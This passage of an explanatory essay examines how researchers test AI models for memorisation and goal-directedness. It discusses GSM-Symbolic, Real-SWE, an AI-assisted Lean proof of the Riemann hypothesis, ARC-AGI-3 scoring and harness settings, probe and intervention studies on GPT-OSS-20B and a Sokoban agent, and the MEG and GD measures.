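|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | The drop disappeared when the examples listed the quantities first | Losing track of which number belongs to which object |
| phi-2 | The drop disappeared when Python did the arithmetic | Trouble calculating with larger numbers |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | It did much worse in the new verbal formats and often gave no answer | Trouble following a format while solving a problem |
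| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | The drop appeared only with the original examples, and larger numbers mattered little | Patterns learned from the training data |

Only the last two models fit the explanation that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed for all of them. Even for these two, Długosz and colleagues call the causes hypotheses, because they looked only at the models' answers and a model may simply be very sensitive to format.

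A better-designed set of variants would make most of these corrections unnecessary. If the tester fills in a template 51 times by the same random procedure, publishes one version and keeps the other 50 private, there is no reason to expect the published version to be easier than the rest. Over many templates, a model that does systematically better on the published versions has probably benefited from seeing them. GSM-Symbolic's originals could differ in difficulty from its variants, because people wrote the originals and the researchers generated the variants later.

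The retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the drops persist in current models. School problems are also little help in answering that question, because a model that solves nearly all the originals and nearly all the variants shows no drop, whatever method it uses.

### Fresh and private problems

A problem written after a model has finished training cannot be in its training data, at least not in the same words. In November 2026, for example, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that was meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

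The models could hardly have trained on criticism of a draft that had just appeared. But the stock reply "this proof has a gap" would usually be right about any such draft, because people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. An objection is evidence that a model has followed the argument only if it identifies the faulty step and explains why it fails. Even then, the readers may have directed the model to that step.

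Developers can include fresh problems in the training data for their next model, so some testers use private material instead. Specific Labs licensed program code from other companies for this purpose. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes ten tasks from those companies' actual work, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that supplies a language model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 came first, with a success rate of 38.8 percent.

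There were 640 scored attempts. If Specific Labs divided them equally, each combination made eight attempts at each task, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80. Ten tasks is a small sample. If they were all equally hard for the model, the standard error of its score would be about 5 percentage points. If it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, the error would be about 15 points, because repeated attempts would add no information.

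Fable 5.1's score is less than half the 80.9 percent that the best model had reached on SWE-bench Verified. The difference can't be attributed to contamination, because the new tasks may simply be harder, as with the altered school problems. They also involve larger changes, often to several connected programs, and conventions peculiar to one company. A model that succeeds can't be recalling the company's own solution unless its code has leaked, but it may be recalling common ways to calculate a tax or issue a refund, which have many examples in public code.

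### A proof that nobody had found

A tester can be most certain that an answer was not in the training data when nobody knew it. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some trivial ones. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, together with a generalization to a larger family of functions.

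*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the source code of the proof instead of a conventional paper. The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions for such a proof just over a week earlier. Does the statement in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it depend on an error in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs? The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files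 compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors.

These checks avoid two problems with the earlier tests. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs, and a judge of conversation may accept a stock reply. When the statement to be proved is right, a proof checker won't reject a correct proof or accept a stock answer. A proof also can't pass by luck, because a single faulty step would make the checker reject it.

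Claude cannot have recalled the complete proof from its training data, because nobody had written one, but it could have recalled parts. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results it uses. Human mathematicians also rely on published theorems, so this doesn't diminish the achievement. It does mean that a solution to an unsolved problem may be a new combination of techniques that the model already knew.

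Alpöge also guided Claude to the proof through months of repeated attempts, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres summarizes. An expert's guidance can supply what a model lacks, for example by recognizing a hopeless approach early. The proof is therefore very strong evidence of what the two could do together, but less direct evidence of what Claude would have done alone. The same report contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its AI produced from a single prompt. An easier theorem proved from one prompt may be better evidence of what a model contributes by itself than a famous one proved with months of advice.

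Failure at an unsolved problem, by contrast, is hardly evidence of anything. Generations of mathematicians wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, so P(fail | goal) is close to one. Successes are not a random sample, because researchers choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. With less famous problems, someone may already have published a solution that the tester missed, and the model may have seen it.

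Alpöge chose to prove the hypothesis and directed Claude toward it, so the proof is not evidence that Claude would have pursued this goal unasked. Claude may still have pursued the goal once it had the task. A long proof needs intermediate results that are useful mainly as steps toward the theorem, and choosing them for that purpose would be goal-directed in a way that adding two numbers is not. The finished code does not show who chose these results, or whether Claude selected them by considering what they would help prove or kept whichever attempts passed the checks.

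An experiment like outcome devaluation could help show whether a model works on a lemma for the sake of the theorem it supports. While the model is working on the lemma, the experimenter could tell it that a shorter route to the theorem has made the lemma unnecessary. The lemma would be as hard and as interesting as before but would no longer contribute to the theorem, so a model that was working on it only for the sake of the theorem should stop.

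## ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unseen games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. The foundation keeps most of the games secret. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made every game by hand, and players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. Whereas Alpöge told Claude what to prove, a player of these games has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

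On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, select a cell or undo its last action. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted players to rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things act with a purpose.

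Of the games, 25 are public. Another 55 are *semi-private* and used to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The last 55 are *fully private* and used for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The foundation leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar policy for its earlier benchmarks. To show why, the foundation published a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human players' moves from a lookup table, which would be useless in the other 110 games.

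### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by the median person among those who completed it (the slower of the middle two if their number is even). An AI that needs a actions scores

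(h/a)²

on that level, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more, with level 1 having weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. Suppose a game has three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 |

The AI's score for the game is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0)/6 = 0.375, or 37.5 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games. An AI that beats the baseline on a level gets a small bonus, but the bonus cannot make up for unfinished levels. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

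These rules make low scores hard to interpret. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total, or 6.7 percent. A model could score 0.5 percent overall by finishing the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline. It could also do so by finishing that level efficiently in four of the 55 semi-private games and scoring nothing elsewhere.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that at least two out of ten people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

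### Working out what counts as winning

When a puzzle comes with instructions, a system can succeed by applying a procedure it has practiced for such instructions. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to discover which outcome to aim for and then find actions that lead there, usually without having seen that outcome in that level. A stored series of key presses does not work in a new level, and blind trial and error uses too many actions. The foundation also ran simulated random players and limited them to one win in 10,000 attempts per level, although it allows easier tutorials. (Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, one time in 355.) Efficient success in later levels is therefore much stronger evidence of a system that chooses actions by where they lead than of a list of responses.

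The foundation describes goal-setting in these games as relying partly on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt it gives every model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model therefore starts with a general goal and only has to find out what counts as winning. Doing well shows that it can work out what a designer had in mind and bring it about. A model with no lasting goals of its own could do this, and so could one with quite different goals that was willing to play. As with Claude's proof, success doesn't show what the model would pursue unasked.

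### True observations and a false picture of the game

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10 percent. The foundation attributed the gap to weaknesses in reasoning and in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. It also argued that current models could reason only in domains they knew well.

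ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two somewhat newer models at the public games to see what went wrong. These models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on the semi-private games. The analysts wrote down a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding assistants compare the models' written reasoning with that strategy. People then checked the findings by hand.

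Most often, a model correctly noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for in the game. In one game, the player has to rotate a container of paint and then pour it to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that poured by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero.

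The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. This is a kind of scripted behavior, since a superficial resemblance triggered a theory the model had learned elsewhere.

In a third kind of failure, a model wins one level with a false theory of the game and then fails the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the attempt ended. The first level alone would have looked like evidence that the model understood the game. Later levels are useful because they require the same knowledge in situations where a false theory no longer works.

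The models still seemed to be trying to win, but with false beliefs about the game, like the minimax player that nobody told about the reversed rule. The evidence is imperfect because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysts used attempts from a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined a move.

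### Forgetting between moves

Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then dropped it. In one game, GPT-5.5 compared it to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn without committing to any. ARC Prize described this as GPT-5.5's failure to compress its observations into a theory. In July 2026, OpenAI found another possible reason for such behavior.

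OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the official test, which seemed oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

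The harness also used *rolling truncation*, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so only about 42 screens would fit, even with one character per cell and no other text. In a long game, the model would no longer have a record of what its early moves did or why it made them.

OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It reasoned for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

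There was some earlier evidence of this. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the test's format was not holding models back and that custom harnesses do not carry over well between games. But the Duke harness gave the model a better memory as well as a strategy, so the success in the first game is what one would expect if memory had been part of the problem.

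Lost memory can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester with both settings on. OpenAI's comparison also used a newer model than those that had failed in March, and it changed two settings that may not matter equally. Still, a person who forgot every thought after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and that would not show that the person couldn't cope with novelty.

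### Why the foundation kept a standard setup

ARC Prize kept its harness, the software around the model, plain because an engineer who knows the games can put much of the solution into it. The score would then measure the engineer's intelligence. The foundation wanted a model to start like a person who walks into the testing center knowing nothing about the games. It also wanted to treat all developers alike, which is difficult if each one brings its own settings.

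After OpenAI's report, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for these games. This distinction answers most of the objection. Different settings for different developers might make comparisons less fair, but he considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

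That seems the right place to draw the line. Retained reasoning lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as every human tester could, without giving it information about any game.

The same article compares OpenAI's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, while the foundation's official scores come from hidden ones, so the two results probably come from different games as well as different setups. Even in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on the public games (13.3 percent) than on the hidden ones (7.8 percent).

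ARC Prize now reports results from two setups, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The *standard harness* carries forward only the notes a model saves. The *provider adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. Unlike the earlier models, it wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules in its reasoning and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves.

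The foundation announced the next results on December 4. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent, using a provider adapter. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first. The table keeps the two sets of games apart:

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
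| March | Opus 4.6 | Hidden | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models improved greatly even without better memory. In the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.2 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September. But the harness still matters a great deal. Gemini 4 Argon appears to fail at about half of what the test requires when judged by its standard score alone, and at almost nothing when judged by its other score.

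GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers, are consistent with OpenAI's explanation. In the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the provider adapter, it stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 percent over the same range. Extra thinking helped mainly when the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out or choose what to write down before it was lost. In the standard harness, maximum effort also cost less than medium effort ($26,098 against $48,090) because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

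The higher figures are better evidence of whether a system can handle a novel situation. They measure what the model can do with a memory of its own reasoning, and customers can use the model in the same way. The standard score measures only how well a model does with its notes alone.

ARC Prize doesn't regard these results as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. A player that has discovered a rule can rely on it for the rest of the game, and there is always a winning state to find.

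### How hidden games become familiar

The conventions of a type of game can become well known even if individual games stay secret. Anyone can play the 25 public games and learn that keys usually move or transform something, that the first level teaches the controls and that a pattern on the screen may be a target. A general routine such as "try each key once, see what changes, then look for two shapes that could match" would help in many hidden games without containing the solution to any of them.

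As a practical test of whether two games were different enough, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game takes 200 lines to solve, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would count against the pair, but one of 250 lines would not. Two games could therefore share three quarters of their solutions and still pass, so the test catches near copies but doesn't ensure that each game is a new kind of problem.

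A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar games. In the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of this type, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one from training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says its authors believe this happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

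The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models these grids as arrays of numbers, with a prompt that doesn't mention the benchmark's name or any colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about the benchmark, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

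ARC-AGI-3 is open to the same strategy, because a program can check whether a player has won. The foundation says it wants to measure systems that nobody has specially prepared for its games. It can refuse a custom harness, which is visible, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after the public games, and its scores do not show whether its training included similar games.

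Teams in the ARC-AGI-3 competition prepare their systems for this kind of game. ARC Prize describes the winner of a midyear prize, Tufa Labs' "The Duck", as a small language model that converts the state of the game into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56 percent. In Chollet's terms, such a system shows system-centric but not fully developer-aware generalization, because its developers knew what kind of game to expect.

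Repeated testing gives developers further information, even if they only see their scores. The 8,466 teams in the two competitions of 2026 submitted 98,208 entries, or about 12 each. Suppose a team enters 12 equally good versions of its program, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 12 scores will on average be about 4.9 points above the program's true level. If the team keeps building on its highest-scoring version, it gradually adapts its program to the hidden games without seeing any of them. A final set of games on which no one has been scored removes this advantage, but only the first time the organizers use it.

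Even with training on the genre, GPT-6 Astra could not just recall a stored solution. It had to work out the rules of each hidden game and find a way to win, which it usually did in fewer moves than a person. Human testers had also played video games before. But training on the genre does weaken the inference from these results to situations of a different kind, such as a task with no winning state or one whose rules change halfway through.

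A benchmark can quickly become too easy. The best score in the competition for ARC-AGI-3's predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. That version is meant to require new ideas, whereas the current games require a player to discover rules that someone else made up.

### Exploring first, and learning the task later

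An ARC-AGI-3 score combines several abilities. A player may lose because it explored badly, misjudged the goal or planned poorly. Another test, WorldTest, separates learning about an environment from using that knowledge. A system first explores an environment freely, with no reward. It is then tested in a related but different environment, where it may have to predict a part of the scene it cannot see, reach a given state or notice that a rule has changed.

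WorldTest resembles the latent learning experiment, in which rats explored a maze for days before there was any food in it. The first phase has nothing to win, so a system can't succeed by luck with a false theory, as Opus 4.7 did in the first level of ka59. It also can't prepare for a particular goal, because it doesn't know what the goal will be. The tester states the task in the second phase, so WorldTest is a cleaner test of whether a system has a world model, while ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether the system can discover its goal.

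## A language model crossing a grid, tested from outside and inside

Arghal and colleagues showed the language model GPT-OSS-20B the whole grid before every move and prompted it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. Unlike a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model had nothing to discover. OpenAI has published the model's weights, so the researchers could also examine its internal activity.

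### Grids turned and reflected

The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten random grids for each of five sizes and six wall densities, 300 in all, and had the model cross each one ten times. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path. On average, 97.3 percent of moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest.

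In open rooms, every move the model made was correct. That is weak evidence of goal pursuit, because following the script "move toward G" would also get every move right when nothing is in the way. The densest mazes are more informative because only one direction is right at each square. Random moves would be correct 25 percent of the time, and the model chose correctly 66.6 percent of the time.

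The experimenters then altered each grid without making it harder. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns) or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy (p-values between 0.179 and 0.949).

The measured effects were small, so the changes probably did not make the task much harder on average. But a model could be strongly biased toward one direction and still produce this result. Suppose 95 percent of its moves are correct when the goal is to its right and 75 percent when the goal is to its left. If random grids put the goal on each side equally often, reflection raises accuracy by 20 points on half the grids and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. The average change is zero, so the statistical test, which looked for a consistent shift in one direction, would miss this bias.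 A tester would have to compare the size of the changes, regardless of sign, with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

Even if the model showed no directional bias, we couldn't tell whether it was pursuing a goal or following a general script, because a routine for finding the shortest path works equally well on a grid and its reflection.

### Keys with nothing to open

In further grids, the experimenters added a key, which the model collected automatically by stepping on its square. They ran about 100 trials of each kind:

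| Grid | Reached the goal | Correct moves | Collected the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

With the door in place, the model fetched the key every time, which a model following the script "move toward G" would not do. However, the prompt included instructions to go to the key first and then to the door, so the model did not have to work out that the key was a means to the goal.

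When there was no door, 75 percent of the model's incorrect moves led toward the key, but it made few incorrect moves. If each run took ten moves, 100 runs would contain about 28 incorrect ones, 21 of them toward the key. Moves in random directions would lead toward the key about half the time, or more often if the key lay in the opposite direction from the goal.

The 67.3 percent is also hard to interpret because Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same path in the grid without a key. If the model would have taken that path half the time without a key, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but if it already took the path 60 percent of the time for some other reason, chance could explain it. The difference in success between the two grids is about four runs, which could also be due to chance.

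If the attraction is real, it has several possible explanations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress. Alternatively, it may pursue keys as a goal in themselves, as the agent trained on keys and chests seemed to. Or its only goal may be to reach G, but it has a false belief that it needs the key.

The prompt makes a mistaken belief quite plausible. It describes how keys and doors work, shows an example grid containing both, and includes the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." A model that took this as general advice might fetch a key just in case.

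Small changes to the prompt could help separate these explanations. If the prompt said that this grid has no door and that the key does nothing, a model that collects the key because of a mistaken belief should stop. Calling the object a pebble should weaken an association with games. If the model values keys, it should accept a longer detour for two keys than for one. The existing results fit a weak preference for keys, but also the other two explanations.

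### A blurred map

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and trained a probe to identify what each square of the grid contained. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified 75.7 percent of the squares correctly. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, identified 39.1 percent.

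The probe usually recognized the agent's and goal's squares, but it often gave neighboring squares the same label. Its best guess for either position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable about walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent. The experimenters suggest that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the grid with information about the next move.

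They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid. They treated the probe's output as that picture and found the shortest paths on it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They concluded that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The paper's other figures weaken this conclusion. On the largest grids, about 12.8 percent of all moves were right only on the decoded grid, while 13.1 percent were right only on the real one. On the smallest grids, the figures were 1.3 and 8.6 percent. If the decoded grid showed what the model believed, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. It did about as well on the largest grids and clearly worse on the smallest, so the probe probably introduced many of the errors in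 the decoded grid. Some of the model's wrong moves will also match the decoded grid by luck, since in an open area two of the four directions often lead toward the place where that grid puts the goal.

Accuracy was higher than for the real grid when the experimenters allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal. But each additional position can make more moves count as correct.

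Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time from the activity before the model's reasoning and 66.5 percent from the activity afterward. Longer sequences were easier to predict from the activity before reasoning, where the probe got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. But a probe that detected only the goal's rough location could do much better than chance by predicting a straight line toward it. The result is therefore good evidence that the activity contains information about where the model will go, but weaker evidence that it contains a plan.

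### Information that a network may not use

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use in its decisions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may, for example, be left over from an earlier processing step.

The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but replacing the activity there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity changed the answer, although a probe could read little about the count from it.

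Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap in GPT-OSS-20B itself. The model had to cross 5-by-5 grids using only information about adjacent squares and squares already revealed. They trained a linear probe to rank the possible moves by remaining distance to the goal. In 37.5 percent of the situations, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. Both were wrong in only 0.2 percent.

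The model evidently had most of the information it needed to choose the right move, but it may not have known which move was right. The experimenters trained the probe on correct answers, so the probe may have combined information that the model never combines. When Luo and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, the model's choices changed little and inconsistently. They had more success with changes modeled on what happens inside the network when a square is blocked instead of free.

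Researchers call such experiments *interventions*. The edits that redirected the mouse in the maze-solving network were another example. Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. But replacing all the activity for the squares of the grid is almost the same as showing the model another grid, and replacing all the activity just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses the particular map or plan that the probes decoded.

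### Redirecting a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, were more successful with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no built-in simulation of the game. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each square and updates them three times before every move.

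The researchers trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which side. The probes also predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board had changed. In some levels, the decoded path first followed a route that would not work, then switched to a longer one that would.

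To test whether the agent used these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. Normally, the agent took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those from randomly generated patterns:

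| Route changed | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the network supplied the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded path also shifted to the new route. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations to decide where to go.

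The intervention alone doesn't prove that the network compares alternative futures, since marking squares as "never" might just work like adding walls. The main evidence for comparison is the set of examples in which a path formed and was then replaced, and Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. But they also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time about when these representations became accurate during training. Together, the results make a good case for planning.

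In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report a comparable result with a language model that writes programs. They gave it lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers identified 122 whose output represented the next subtask before the model had begun it. When they copied this output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases, counting partial matches. The copied output therefore represented the operation rather than a particular sequence of symbols. However, the model did not rely heavily on these 122 heads, and its performance dropped sharply only when the researchers disabled 250.

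The model also didn't seem to keep the subtask in memory as it wrote. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written, and does what remains. Halfway through, they changed what the heads read from the instructions, and the model switched to another subtask. If GPT-OSS-20B works the same way, its goal of reaching G may exist mainly in the prompt and would last only as long as the model can reread it.

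### Two scores for goal-directedness

Interventions help show how a system produces its behavior. Two other methods measure how goal-directed the behavior is. The score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues compares predictions based on a given goal with random guessing. For a single choice among n actions, the prediction takes the form

π_β(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β describes how reliably the system chooses the better ones. The score uses the β that predicts best:

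MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n) ].

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β then predicts exactly these odds, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 = 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The scores add up over a series of decisions.

The same calculation roughly measures how strongly the useless key attracted the model. Both paths are equally good for reaching G, so that goal alone predicts no preference. A goal that includes collecting the key can predict the observed 67.3 percent, and it scores 0.06 on this choice, less than a tenth of the maximum. But that goal would score just as high if the model only believed that it needed the key.

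MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent's score fell toward zero as they made its moves more random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy for that goal also fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behavior stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming only for those.

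The result depends on which outcomes the tester considers. If those outcomes include the system's own actions, the trivial goal "do whatever this policy does" can earn the highest score. The measure also describes behavior only in observed situations. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, score a model by how much it achieves of what its abilities allow, with random behavior counting as zero:

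GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random).

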